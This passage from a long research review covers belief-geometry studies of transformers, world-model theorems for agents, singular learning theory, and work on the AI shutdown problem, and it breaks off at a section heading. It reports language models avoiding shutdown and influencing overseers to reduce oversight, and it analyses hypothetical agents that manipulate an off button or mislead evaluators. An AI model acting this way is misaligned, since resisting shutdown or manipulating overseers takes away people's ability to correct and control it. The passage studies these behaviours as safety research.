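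Regression can produce apparent patterns from noise, so the researchers ran several controls. They fitted the projection to 20% of the data, and it also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the strings, the regression put every point at the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually as training improved the network's predictions. Overfitting was already unlikely, because the regression had only 195 adjustable numbers to match about 88,000 strings. The prediction would have failed if the real beliefs had fitted no better than the shuffled ones, and it could not have been adjusted afterwards because the machine's probabilities determine the shape.

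But the fractal is weaker evidence than it looks, because a network that stored only its probabilities for the next letter could produce the same picture. For this machine, a linear formula converts beliefs about the hidden state into those probabilities, and another converts them back.

Shai and colleagues' second experiment avoids this problem. Its hidden process outputs two random bits, then a third that is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ, and then repeats. If you know that a new group of three is about to start, the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The same is true if you know that the first bit of a group was 0, but then you also know that the third bit will equal the second. An ideal predictor has to remember this difference. The process has 36 distinct belief states, and the distances between them closely matched the distances between the network's representations of them,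 with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect match). When distances between next-bit forecasts were used instead, the R² was only 0.31.

This success depended on some freedom in choosing which layers to examine. Shai and colleagues couldn't recover the beliefs from any single layer, including the last, but could from all the layers together. They explain that, before reaching the output, a network can discard distinctions that don't affect the next bit. This is reasonable, but the option of combining layers gave the prediction another chance to succeed. The theory also doesn't require a network to store beliefs in a form that linear regression can find, and an existing hand-built transformer solved this task perfectly without doing so. A negative result would therefore have counted against a hypothesis about trained transformers, but not against the theory of ideal prediction.

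### A surprise and a sharper test

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found an unexpected second fractal halfway through a one-layer transformer trained on the same family of machines. It didn't match the ideal beliefs. They attribute this to the transformer's attention, which handles all the earlier letters at once and can only add up a separate correction for each, whereas proper updating goes through the letters in order. When they changed the equations to reflect this limit, they got the second fractal.

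This fit was made afterwards, but it was fairly strict because the new equations also determine how quickly older letters lose influence. If the machine moves to each of the other states with 15% probability, the weight on a letter should be multiplied by 1 − 3 × 0.15 = 0.55 with each step back. The weights in the trained network closely followed this rule.

The clearest test compares two numerical predictions. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined the outputs of five hidden processes into a single stream with 432 possible symbols. Beliefs about each process vary in two dimensions, so a network that tracks the five separately needs 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions. A network that tracks every combination of their states needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242, about 135 of which would account for 95% of the variation. In the network trained on this stream,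 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation.

The network in the main experiment had only 120 dimensions, so it couldn't have held all 242, but networks with 480 dimensions gave similar results. The researchers then replaced 20% of the symbols with random ones, so tracking the processes separately made predictions somewhat less accurate. The network still settled on using close to ten dimensions. With more noise, networks first dropped to using about ten dimensions, then used more later in training.

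### Larger models and ordinary text

These networks were tiny, and their training data came entirely from artificial processes. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six openly available language models, the largest with about nine billion parameters, in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave each model strings of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden processes. They had designed 30 of these themselves, so those 30 were probably not in the models' training data. The models learned to predict the letters as they read. For every model and process, regression on the best layer recovered the ideal beliefs with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

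Balcells and colleagues also edited the models' activity to represent a different belief. The forecasts moved towards those the new belief implied, whereas inserting a random belief did not cause this shift. This is better evidence than regression alone that the models use the information.

The high R² values need careful interpretation because the researchers chose processes that the models already predicted well. For most types of process, regression also did surprisingly well on control strings in which each letter depended at most on the one before it. The evidence for richer beliefs is therefore that regression did better on the real strings than on the controls, which was true for most processes but not all. The smallest model was no better than a rule using only the last letter on 10 of the 20 processes in two of the four families. An ideal belief includes a forecast of the next letter,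 so the edits may have worked by changing only that forecast. The researchers leave this possibility open.

Several members of this team work at Simplex, as do the researchers who wrote much of the earlier work, so tests from elsewhere are valuable. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had a language model write ordinary-looking prose while an outside program pushed the model's activity in one of eight unrelated directions. From one token (a word or part of a word) to the next, the direction switched to a neighbour on an imaginary ring of eight five per cent of the time and otherwise stayed the same. Jerpelea then trained a new network of 110 million parameters on the text.

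Regression recovered an ideal observer's beliefs about the current direction with an R² of 0.49. But a control network, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, scored 0.41 on the same documents. So at most a small part of the fit comes from having learned the ring. The difference between the networks vanished before the first switch in each document, as the theory implies, because knowing where the direction tends to move doesn't help until it has moved.

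Jerpelea also asked whether the network arranges the eight states themselves in a ring. It seemed to at first, but a network that merely remembered the last few words would give the same impression, because the previous state is always a neighbour. When Jerpelea used only text from before the first switch, the ring was no longer visible. Jerpelea then tried a more sensitive search and found a circular pattern in which the true order of the states fitted better than any of the 2,519 alternatives. Such a fit would be very unlikely by chance, but Jerpelea turned to that search after the simpler method had failed.

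### Agents that must contain a model

*General agents contain world models*, by Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), proves that an agent that is good enough at a wide range of long tasks must have a model of the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued that an intelligent machine can do without one, since the world is its own best model. The theorem is about systems that pursue goals, which a text predictor doesn't have to do.

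They make these assumptions:

1. The environment has finitely many states. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and the effects of its actions have fixed probabilities.
2. Someone can give the agent a goal made of up to *n* sub-goals in order, or a choice between several such sequences.
3. For every such goal, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best that any agent could achieve.

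Let *P* be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. From the agent's choices alone, an outsider can then estimate *P* with an error of at most

√[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For example, suppose an event has a probability of 50% and an agent always achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate. The estimate of that probability is within 0.075 of the truth if the agent can handle goals with 101 sub-goals, and within 0.024 if it can handle goals with 1,001. Kosoy tries to prove that a learner will have low regret, whereas Richens and colleagues assume something similar and work out what the agent must have learned.

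The method is to offer the agent revealing choices. Suppose a robot has a lever that works with some unknown probability. You tell the robot to either turn left and then have the lever work at most *k* times in 100 pulls, or turn right and then have it work more than *k* times. An ideal robot picks the more likely option. If it turns right for every *k* up to 69 and left from 70 onwards, the lever must work about 70% of the time. You only need to see which way the robot turns for each *k*, without looking inside it.

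This result is much stronger than a theorem from 1970, often summarised as saying that every good controller must be a model of what it controls. Richens and colleagues point out that a controller can satisfy the 1970 theorem by doing the same thing in every state. Their own theorem doesn't apply to agents concerned only with the immediate result of their next action. They prove that such an agent can be optimal even though its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities.

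Richens and colleagues tested whether the theorem's conclusion holds when its assumptions don't. They trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, and gave some of them more experience than others. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the error bound guaranteed nothing. The method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error. As the agents learned to handle longer goals, the error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the goal length. If it had stayed high, we would have learned little from the theorem about imperfect agents. The result is encouraging, but the environment was very small.

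Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that can't see everything and agents that choose partly at random. The theorem applies to a random agent only if it always achieves more than half of the best possible success rate. In the lever example, a robot that tossed a coin to decide which way to turn would succeed half the time, which is always at least half of the best possible rate, but its turns would reveal nothing about the lever. Cifuentes also proved that an agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed. The paper contains proofs but no new experiments.

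The recovered model may not exist as a separate part of the agent. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's behaviour contains the information in this model, but note that the agent may not use it for planning. The translation theorem for natural latents has the same limitation.

### How complicated a solution is

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes how a learner chooses between simple and complicated solutions. It measures a solution's complexity by how precisely the model's parameters have to be set. Suppose a model has two parameters, *u* and *v*, and its error is *u*² + *v*². The settings with an error below ε form a disc, and making ε 100 times smaller makes the disc's area 100 times smaller. If the error is just *u*², then *v* can take any value, and the same change in ε makes the area of low-error settings only ten times smaller.

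In general, the volume of good settings near a solution shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. The coefficient is 1 in the first example and ½ in the second. A lower coefficient means there are more ways to change the model without making it worse, and in this sense the solution is simpler.

For a Bayesian learner with *n* examples, the theory gives each region of solutions a score of approximately

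*F* = *nL* + λ ln *n*

where *L* is the average error. The learner favours the region with the lowest score. Suppose a simple solution has *L* = 0.3 and λ = 10, and a complicated one has *L* = 0.2 and λ = 40. After 1,000 examples, their scores are about 369 and 476, so the simple solution wins. After 5,000, the scores are about 1,585 and 1,341, so the complicated one wins. The learner switches rather suddenly at about 2,300 examples. This suggests that learning may proceed in stages, with accuracy and complexity rising together.

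Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for such stages in two small transformers. One was a language model with about three million parameters, and the other, with about 50,000, learned to fit straight-line relationships between numbers. The researchers repeatedly estimated the learning coefficient during training and marked a boundary between stages wherever it levelled off. They found five stages in each network.

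They then looked for changes in what the networks could do. In the first 900 steps, the language model learned which tokens tend to follow which. By step 6,500 it had learned common short phrases. Over the next two stages, it built a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow again. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in the fifth stage. They also found changes in four of the other network's five stages. Retraining from different random starting points gave similar stages.

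This is less of a prediction than the belief fractal or the figure of ten dimensions. The theory didn't specify how many stages there would be, when they would begin or what the networks would learn in them. Hoogland and colleagues chose their measures of behaviour separately for each network, partly from earlier work on the same kind of language model. It would have counted against the approach if the boundaries had matched no visible change. But Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed other changes, so it is hard to say how impressive the matches are. In the theory's favour, more familiar measures of the error's curvature around a solution didn't show the same clear boundaries in the number-fitting network.

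The learning coefficient also fell during some stages, whereas in the theory's usual account of a transition, it rises. A fall can still improve the score if the error stays the same, but Hoogland and colleagues say that fully explaining these stages is an open problem. They call their results preliminary and say that nobody has yet shown that changes in the coefficient cause changes in the network.

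A more basic objection is that networks aren't Bayesian learners. A commenter on John Wentworth's 2025 update argued that Bayesian learning amounts to testing every possible setting of the parameters on all the data, while gradient descent uses information only from settings close to the current one. Suppose a solution has 1,000 parts and is useless until all of them are in place. Gradient descent would have to find it by luck, which would take time exponential in 1,000. If the network can learn the solution in useful pieces of at most 50 parts, the time is exponential only in 50. What a network learns therefore depends on the paths between solutions as well as the solutions themselves. The commenter said they hadn't worked this out mathematically.

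One real example is learning which 50 bits of a longer string determine whether an answer is odd or even. A Bayesian learner with unlimited computing power would need few examples, because each one rules out about half the remaining wrong possibilities. Gradient descent gets almost no useful signal until it has found all 50 bits.

Hoogland and colleagues accept that Bayesian inference differs in many ways from ordinary training, and they use the theory as an analogy to guide their search. To defend the analogy, they cite 2023 work by Zhongtian Chen and others, who found that in very small networks both kinds of learning switched suddenly between solutions, and that the estimated learning coefficient changed at the same moments. That supports using the coefficient to detect changes, but it doesn't answer the commenter's main point, because a theory that compares only the finished solutions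 can't predict which ones gradient descent will reach. The commenter also considered the theory a good starting point.

### Beliefs without goals

Kosoy argued that we can learn little about future systems from experiments on current ones unless a theory explains what should stay the same. Belief geometry meets this standard fairly well. Its main idea comes from a theory of prediction that doesn't depend on the type of network, and the idea has held up, with exceptions, in models ranging from a transformer with 64 dimensions to ones with billions of parameters.

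However, researchers can calculate the correct shape only when they know the process that generates the data. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that for ordinary language, the ideal beliefs would have more dimensions than the network has room for. A language model would have to compress them, and the theory doesn't yet predict how. A researcher who found no beliefs about the real world in a frontier model therefore couldn't tell whether the theory was wrong or the beliefs were in an unfamiliar form. Finding such beliefs wouldn't guarantee a sound model of the world either. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), which extends this work to interacting agents, cites an earlier warning that networks can pass standard tests for a world model while tracking the world incoherently.

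These theories also concern what a system has learned, whereas alignment depends on what it does with that knowledge. Two agents can have the same accurate model of a hospital, and one can use it to treat patients while the other uses it to harm them. Richens and colleagues suggest that extracting an agent's model could let people check whether its plans are safe, even if the agent understands its environment better than they do. The extracted model should become more accurate as the agent gets better at long tasks, which is when safety concerns become more serious. But their theorem assumes an agent that competently pursues whatever goal someone gives it. An agent with its own goals could deliberately make misleading choices, and the theorem would no longer guarantee that the extracted model is accurate.

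A developer can measure the learning coefficient without the network's cooperation and without guessing what the network is learning. They could use the measurement to notice that something important had changed during training, but would still have to find out whether the network had learned some grammar or acquired a new goal.

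## The shutdown problem: from theorem to a training method

A developer who discovered that a network had acquired a dangerous goal would want to switch it off. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues asked whether a highly capable agent would let the developer do so. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it. A corrigible agent lets its makers alter it or turn it off, doesn't deceive them, repairs its safety measures if they break, and builds only agents that are corrigible too. The shutdown problem is a small part of this and concerns an agent with an off button. Of the eight pieces of work, the one on the shutdown problem has come closest to producing a tool for engineers.

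### Why an agent would interfere with the button

In the simplest model, an agent acts once, sees whether its programmers have pressed the shutdown button, and then acts again. It values its normal work if they haven't, and shutting down if they have.

Suppose the work is worth 10 to the agent and the programmers will press the button with a probability of 50%. The agent can lower this probability to 10% or raise it to 90%, but the effort reduces the value of its work to 9. Its expected utility then depends on how much it values shutting down:

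| Value of shutting down | Leave the button alone | Prevent a press | Cause a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8.0 | **8.7** | 6.3 |
| 14 | 12.0 | 9.5 | **13.5** |
| 10 | **10.0** | 9.1 | 9.9 |

In the first row, preventing a press is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 6 = 8.7, so the agent interferes even though its work suffers. In the second row, it wants the button pressed, and if it can't reach the button, it might do something harmful to make the programmers press it. The agent leaves the button alone only if the two values are close, and they have to be closer still if interfering takes little effort. The values can also easily stop being close. An agent that unexpectedly won the lottery, for example, would have more to lose from shutting down.

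Stuart Armstrong, a co-author, had proposed a way to keep the balance, called utility indifference. It adds a correction to the agent's utility so that, whatever the agent does, shutting down is worth exactly as much as the agent would expect from carrying on. Soares and colleagues proved that an agent with one version of this correction won't sacrifice any of its normal goals to change the chance that the button is pressed. But the agent plans as if nobody will ever press the button, which causes two problems.

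One problem is that the agent has no reason to keep shutdown working. If it writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site, it won't accept even a tiny delay to make the machines stop when the button is pressed. The other problem is that the agent can gain by having the button pressed when its luck is bad. Suppose its work is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the coin, it expects 5 on average. But if it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, when the work is worth 10. The correction then makes being shut down worth 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm.

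Soares and colleagues concluded that nobody had a solution. They emphasised that they didn't expect to attach literal buttons to real agents and were studying a toy model to understand corrigibility in general.

### An agent with gaps in its preferences

In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) makes the difficulty more general. He asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems about agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions, such as having transitive preferences, predicting their own later choices when they plan, and caring about the results of interfering with the button but not about the interference itself. The first theorem shows that such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects with the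 button unpressed to what it expects with the button pressed, and will try to cause a press if it has the opposite preference. Thornley also finds that more patient agents will give up more to manipulate the button.

The theorem suggests building an agent that has no preference about when it shuts down. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, call this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. The agent can prefer one trajectory to another if they last equally long, but has no preference between any two of different lengths.

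This differs from valuing short and long trajectories equally. Suppose an agent can write a memo that scores 6 or 7 in a short run, or 10 in a long one. A POST agent prefers the short 7 to the short 6, but has no preference between either of them and the long 10. No utility function can represent this, because it would have to give the long 10 the same utility as both the short 7 and the short 6, which have different utilities. Economists call such preferences incomplete. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), which models shutdown as a signalling game between a human and a machine, also argues for incomplete preferences.

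Thornley and colleagues define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. This may suggest that the agent would choose at random whether to resist shutdown. They reply that real actions rarely fix how long an agent will run, and only change the probabilities. They argue that a POST agent will be neutral about those probabilities, meaning that it won't give up anything to shift them. Otherwise it would be like someone who freely decides to toss a coin and then pays to bias it.

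To conclude from neutrality that an agent will accept shutdown, we must also assume that resisting always requires the agent to give up something it cares about. That is plausible if resisting takes time or resources. But a more capable agent might be able to resist while giving up very little, and neutrality doesn't rule out resistance when the agent gives up nothing.

### Rewarding variety

To train such an agent, Thornley and colleagues have it play the same game many times in a row, and reduce its reward for choosing a length it has already chosen often. They call this scheme DReST, for "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories". In round *i*, the reward for collecting a coin of value *c* is

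λ^(*N* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, *N* is how many times the agent has already chosen the current length, *k* is the number of possible lengths, and *m* is the most it could collect in a game of that length.

Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long game in the first two rounds. In round three, collecting everything in another long game earns 0.9¹ = 0.9, while collecting everything in a short game earns 0.9⁻¹, or about 1.11. The agent can't tell which round it is in, so it can't alternate between lengths. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximizes expected reward chooses each length equally often and collects as much as possible in each.

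In their main test environment, an agent moves around a small grid with walls and three coins, worth 1, 2 and 3. The game ends after four steps unless the agent steps on a button that adds four more. The researchers trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward for collecting coins. Each agent was a table of action probabilities rather than a neural network.

They measured two things. Usefulness is the average fraction of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen. Neutrality measures how evenly it chooses between lengths. If *p* is the probability of each length, then

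neutrality = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

An agent that presses the button half the time has a neutrality of −(0.5 × −1) − (0.5 × −1) = 1, the maximum for two lengths. If it presses the button 97% of the time, the two terms are 0.97 × 0.044 = 0.043 and 0.03 × 5.059 = 0.152, so its neutrality is about 0.19. The ordinary agents had an average neutrality of 0.199, and the DReST agents 0.995. Usefulness was slightly lower with DReST, at 0.900 compared with 0.936.

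One objection is that developers may not know *m*, the most an agent could achieve in the time available. Thornley and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2025) therefore trained agents without dividing by *m*, in a grid where one length offered a coin worth 1 and the other a coin of varying value. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 when the second coin was worth anything from 0.1 to 10, so a rough estimate of *m* might be good enough, at least in a grid.

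### From grids to language models

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, applied the scheme to neural networks using two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested the networks on grids they hadn't seen in training. The team also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on multiple-choice questions about coins and buttons. In June 2026 they reported results for two larger models in a post with the same title. In the table, the figure before each arrow is for an agent without DReST training.

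| Agent | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO network | 0.000 → 0.747 | 0.667 → 0.742 |
| A2C network | 0.000 → 0.769 | 0.635 → 0.742 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.000 → 0.966 | 1.000 → 1.000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.009 → 0.998 | 1.000 → 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.709 → 0.999 | 0.944 → 1.000 |

On unfamiliar grids, the DReST networks were noticeably less neutral than the simple agents. Their score of 0.75 corresponds to choosing one length about 79% of the time. But they were more useful than the ordinary networks, which surprised the researchers. The ordinary networks had done better on the training grids, so Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choice stopped the DReST networks from fitting those grids too closely.

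These scores show that an agent has learned to vary its choices, but not that it will accept shutdown. Cullen and colleagues therefore gave the small Llama model 100 scenarios in which it could earn more by influencing a human overseer and so reducing oversight. An ordinarily trained version did this 91% of the time and the DReST version 47%. That is a large fall, but we would expect about the same rate from a model that had only learned to pick between two options at random.

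The June experiment rules out this explanation for the larger models. In one of its 500 test questions, a model is drafting a mayor's speech. There is a 60% chance that the model will be shut down early and the speech will score 4, and a 40% chance that it will be shut down late and the speech will score 9. The model can spend time changing the chances to 30% and 70%, but the scores then fall to 3 and 8. Interfering raises the expected score from 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.0 to 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.5. But it makes the speech worse whether shutdown comes early or late, so a neutral agent would refuse.

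After training, Qwen's average probability of interfering fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. Random answering doesn't explain the drops, because it would have moved both towards 0.5. The training questions involved only outcomes that were certain, and Thornley had argued that agents trained this way would become neutral about uncertain outcomes. The models moved in that direction, so the result confirms his prediction as well as being a step towards a tool. But they became only partly neutral, since a fully neutral agent would never interfere in these cases. They also chose from a list that gave the probabilities and scores, whereas an agent at work would have to notice for itself that it could affect its own shutdown.

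### Is the cure worth its price?

David Thorstad, who also criticised the power-seeking theorems, thinks this research may be solving a problem that its theorems don't establish. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) compares an AI to his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone, but prefers to drop it once told to. Similarly, an AI that receives an urgent request to shut down learns that carrying on may be disastrous, and if it cares about what people want, it also has a reason to obey. Thornley's first theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button.

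Thornley's defence is that we can't count on an AI caring about the right things. Thorstad accepts that full alignment is hard, but says an AI could fall well short of it without being so indifferent to people that it would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. Soares and colleagues had already described an intermediate case, in which programmers tell an AI to maximise people's inner satisfaction and it isn't sure what satisfies them. It might conclude that drugs do, and resist when the programmers try to turn it off, because it expects people to be more satisfied if it carries on. Such an AI cares about people and listens to them, but draws the wrong conclusion. The example shows that concern for people isn't always enough, but not how likely the failure is.

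The experimental evidence is also mixed. Thorstad discusses a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen leading models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for another problem would shut them down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining exactly how to comply. Thorstad reasonably infers that unclear instructions caused much of the behaviour, and that one harmless task can't show what a model would do if a catastrophe were at stake.

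His other objection is that neutrality makes agents less capable. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long game offers two. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets two coins, while a neutral agent averages 1.5. If the long game offers 100 coins, the neutral agent averages 50.5 and misses almost half of the coins it could have had. Yet both agents score 1 for usefulness, because the measure compares an agent only with what was possible in a game of the length it chose.

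Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness, but answer that a neutral agent in the real world would rarely face a choice between fixed lengths. They say it would act like an ordinary agent that was certain it couldn't affect when it would shut down, and such an agent could still write a good speech or run a business. They plan to test this. Even if they are right, a neutral agent would give up any benefit that depended on sacrificing something to run for longer. In the speech example, it loses half a point on average. Whether this loss is acceptable depends on how likely resistance is, so Thorstad wants better evidence of the danger before developers accept it.

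The method's defenders see neutrality as a safeguard for cases where alignment has failed, so it has to be easier to train than good goals. Thornley and colleagues think it will be, because neutrality is a simple condition and developers can easily observe how long a trajectory lasts. Human values are complicated, and it is hard to judge whether an AI has served them. The argument is plausible, but nobody has yet compared how well the two kinds of training carry over to unfamiliar situations.

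The obvious alternatives have problems too. Goldstein and Robinson's *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes an AI whose final goal is to be shut down. If it escaped control, it would switch itself off instead of harming people. They recognise that it might manipulate people into shutting it down, as in the second row of the first table, but argue that this danger is less serious than Soares and colleagues thought. In 2022, David Dalrymple proposed giving the AI goals that run out after a fixed time. Thornley and colleagues reply that there may be no period long enough for the AI to be useful and short enough to be safe.

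### When a funder asks for a tool

Dalrymple later designed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It set out in advance what its mathematics had to produce. Researchers were to develop a language for describing the world and stating what counts as safe, and software for checking proofs about both. They were then to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check another AI's proposed actions and give a proved limit on the risk of harm. Finally, they were to demonstrate the approach on practical problems such as running an electricity grid.

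Fixed deliverables make it harder to change the criterion for success afterwards, which Wentworth and Lorell could do with their image editor. They also reward work that other people can inspect and use. But if a gatekeeper kept a grid stable, that would be evidence about grids, and it wouldn't show that anyone could describe the whole world accurately enough to contain an AI that was looking for gaps in the description.

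Thornley's method has the same difficulty. Its tests use agents that can't resist shutdown, since the researchers can stop a grid game or a language model whenever they like. The method is meant for agents that could resist, and the first serious test on such an agent might also be the first dangerous failure. Cullen and colleagues plan to try the method on language-model agents that operate computers and browse the web. If neutrality weakened as the agents became more capable, that would be a useful warning.

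Judging the research only by its tools would also have undervalued the 2015 paper. It offered no working method, but it made the difficulty precise enough for Thornley to find an assumption he could drop. Part of the later progress came from requiring less of the agent. Thornley's three requirements don't include that an agent pass on its willingness to shut down to any agents it builds, which was where utility indifference failed most clearly. Soares and colleagues ideally wanted an agent that understands it may be flawed and therefore welcomes correction. A neutral agent doesn't need that understanding, which makes it easier to train but leaves their original question unanswered.

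## What the researchers say about their own progress

Several of the researchers behind these results have published assessments of their own work. Soares, who co-wrote the 2015 paper on shutdown, gave the bluntest one. In December 2020 he wrote that the research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Such an assessment is easier to interpret if the researcher said beforehand what the work was meant to achieve. It also matters whether they think the ideas were wrong or only that time is running out, because a lack of time isn't evidence against a theory.

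### What failed at MIRI

The project Soares meant began in 2017. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quotes the aims MIRI announced for it in 2018, which included finding "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization". Soares said he had hoped for practical foundations, not reliant on gradient descent, for an AI that people could align. In Rice and Manheim's terms, this is closest to precise specification, since one well-understood system would have been enough. The quoted aims include no deadline or test.

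In December 2019, MIRI felt it was making "steady progress" on the project, though the concrete results had disappointed it. Its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported "less concrete progress than we expected", and the organisation began to scale the work back.

Soares used "failure" to mean that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the project to keep putting their main efforts into it. He didn't know whether the cause was their own poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Only the last of these would mean that the ideas were wrong, and he and many colleagues still had some hope for them. But he thought the work was moving too slowly, given how soon someone might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. He argued that in a field with a deadline, it can be better to give up on slow work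 and look for something with a real chance of finishing in time.

The verdict doesn't cover logical induction, functional decision theory or MIRI's other published work on agents. A MIRI employee later said in an online discussion that MIRI was scaling back the projects begun in 2017 but still pursuing agent foundations. In the same 2020 statement, MIRI named Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism and Garrabrant's Cartesian frames as its most interesting public work of the year. (Cartesian frames describe agency without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its environment.) The research that Soares thought had failed was private, so outsiders can't judge which of his three explanations is right.

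### Too little time, or too hard?

Soares and Yudkowsky later became discouraged about more than this one project. Around 2022, a colleague wrote that both men felt their past alignment research had failed and knew of no new direction promising enough to focus on. A surprised commenter had assumed that work on topics like logical induction and decision theory was still in progress. The colleague replied that some of it was, but that Soares and Yudkowsky objected to its pace: "the fruit is being borne too slowly" for the work to matter to humanity's survival. Neither man had checked the colleague's account of his views.

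In January 2024, MIRI announced that it was making policy and communications its main priorities, hoping that governments would agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It wrote that progress in the field, "including at MIRI", had been small compared with what was required, and that it had become more pessimistic about technical work succeeding unless governments gave researchers more time. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was that AGI would arrive in nine years. One person at MIRI disagreed with the new priorities in a footnote, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term.

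MIRI (2024) announced in June that its Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. It praised the team's "stellar work" but explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had become "increasingly pessimistic about this type of work yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes".

A reader of *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) asked why MIRI had stopped supporting this research. MIRI wanted a pause in AI development, and a pause is useful only if people use the extra time. If lack of time were the only problem, MIRI should have wanted the research to continue. The January statement suggests another reason. Soares and Yudkowsky believed that humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence, and should first enhance human intelligence and leave the problem to the smarter people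 who result. The reader had anticipated this too, noting that those people would presumably want as much earlier work as possible to build on. That seems right unless the earlier work is of little use, and MIRI's praise for the team suggests that MIRI didn't think it was.

In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), someone asked why a rational donor should choose MIRI over other organisations. A MIRI employee, giving a personal view, called the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI. The employee also said that a research push in 2020 and 2021 was "absolutely the right bet" but resulted in "(essentially) nothing". Both statements can be true, because a good bet can fail. But anyone who judges a project by whether it was a good bet won't treat its failure as strong evidence against the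 people who chose it.

### Kosoy's rate of progress

Kosoy also worries about time, but she has more confidence in her ideas. Her declared aim is a general mathematical theory of agents that can be used to prove that an AI design is aligned under stated assumptions. In April 2023, she wrote in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that progress had been "pretty good so far" for the hours worked and that no obstacle had cast doubt on the whole project, though most of the work still lay ahead. She was fairly optimistic that her agenda would lead to a solution to alignment, but found it much harder to say whether the solution would arrive in time. In October 2026, she and Pathak described their newest result as a small step.

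She also divided the development of her alignment protocol, Physicalist Superimitation, into stages that an outsider could use to check her progress. They start with an informal model, then a rigorous toy model with unrealistic assumptions, then a model realistic enough that someone could build it in ideal conditions, for example if all other AI development stopped for a century. In 2023 she placed the protocol at the informal stage and gave no dates for the later ones.

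Around the end of 2024, Kosoy reviewed what had changed. By far the biggest known fault in the theory behind her protocol was that an agent couldn't treat the running of a computation as bad. If the user hated the idea of a computer simulating someone in pain, for example, the AI would ignore that. Kosoy had proposed a solution in a short post and thought it potentially very important. She wrote that her work on describing hypotheses efficiently was "still very much open".

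In the same review, Kosoy said that two papers were on the way, one on regret bounds and one on "ambiguous" online learning. Her list of posts shows that both had appeared by the end of June 2025. Her prediction was correct, though it is easy to predict a paper that is nearly finished. The announcement of the first, *New Paper*, also includes the caveat that the paper's bounds were "not quite as tight" as those of the theory it generalised.

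Kosoy has had less success in expanding the programme. When Soares argued that adding researchers to an alignment programme doesn't help much, Kosoy replied that hers had many problems people could work on in parallel, and she planned to speed up progress by a significant factor through recruiting. She later asked donors, in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, to pay for a third member of her research group, then herself and Appel, but raised nothing. She has had other collaborators, including Pathak and several students, but in her 2024 review she still considered the shortage of competent researchers the bottleneck.

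### Wentworth's missing multiplier

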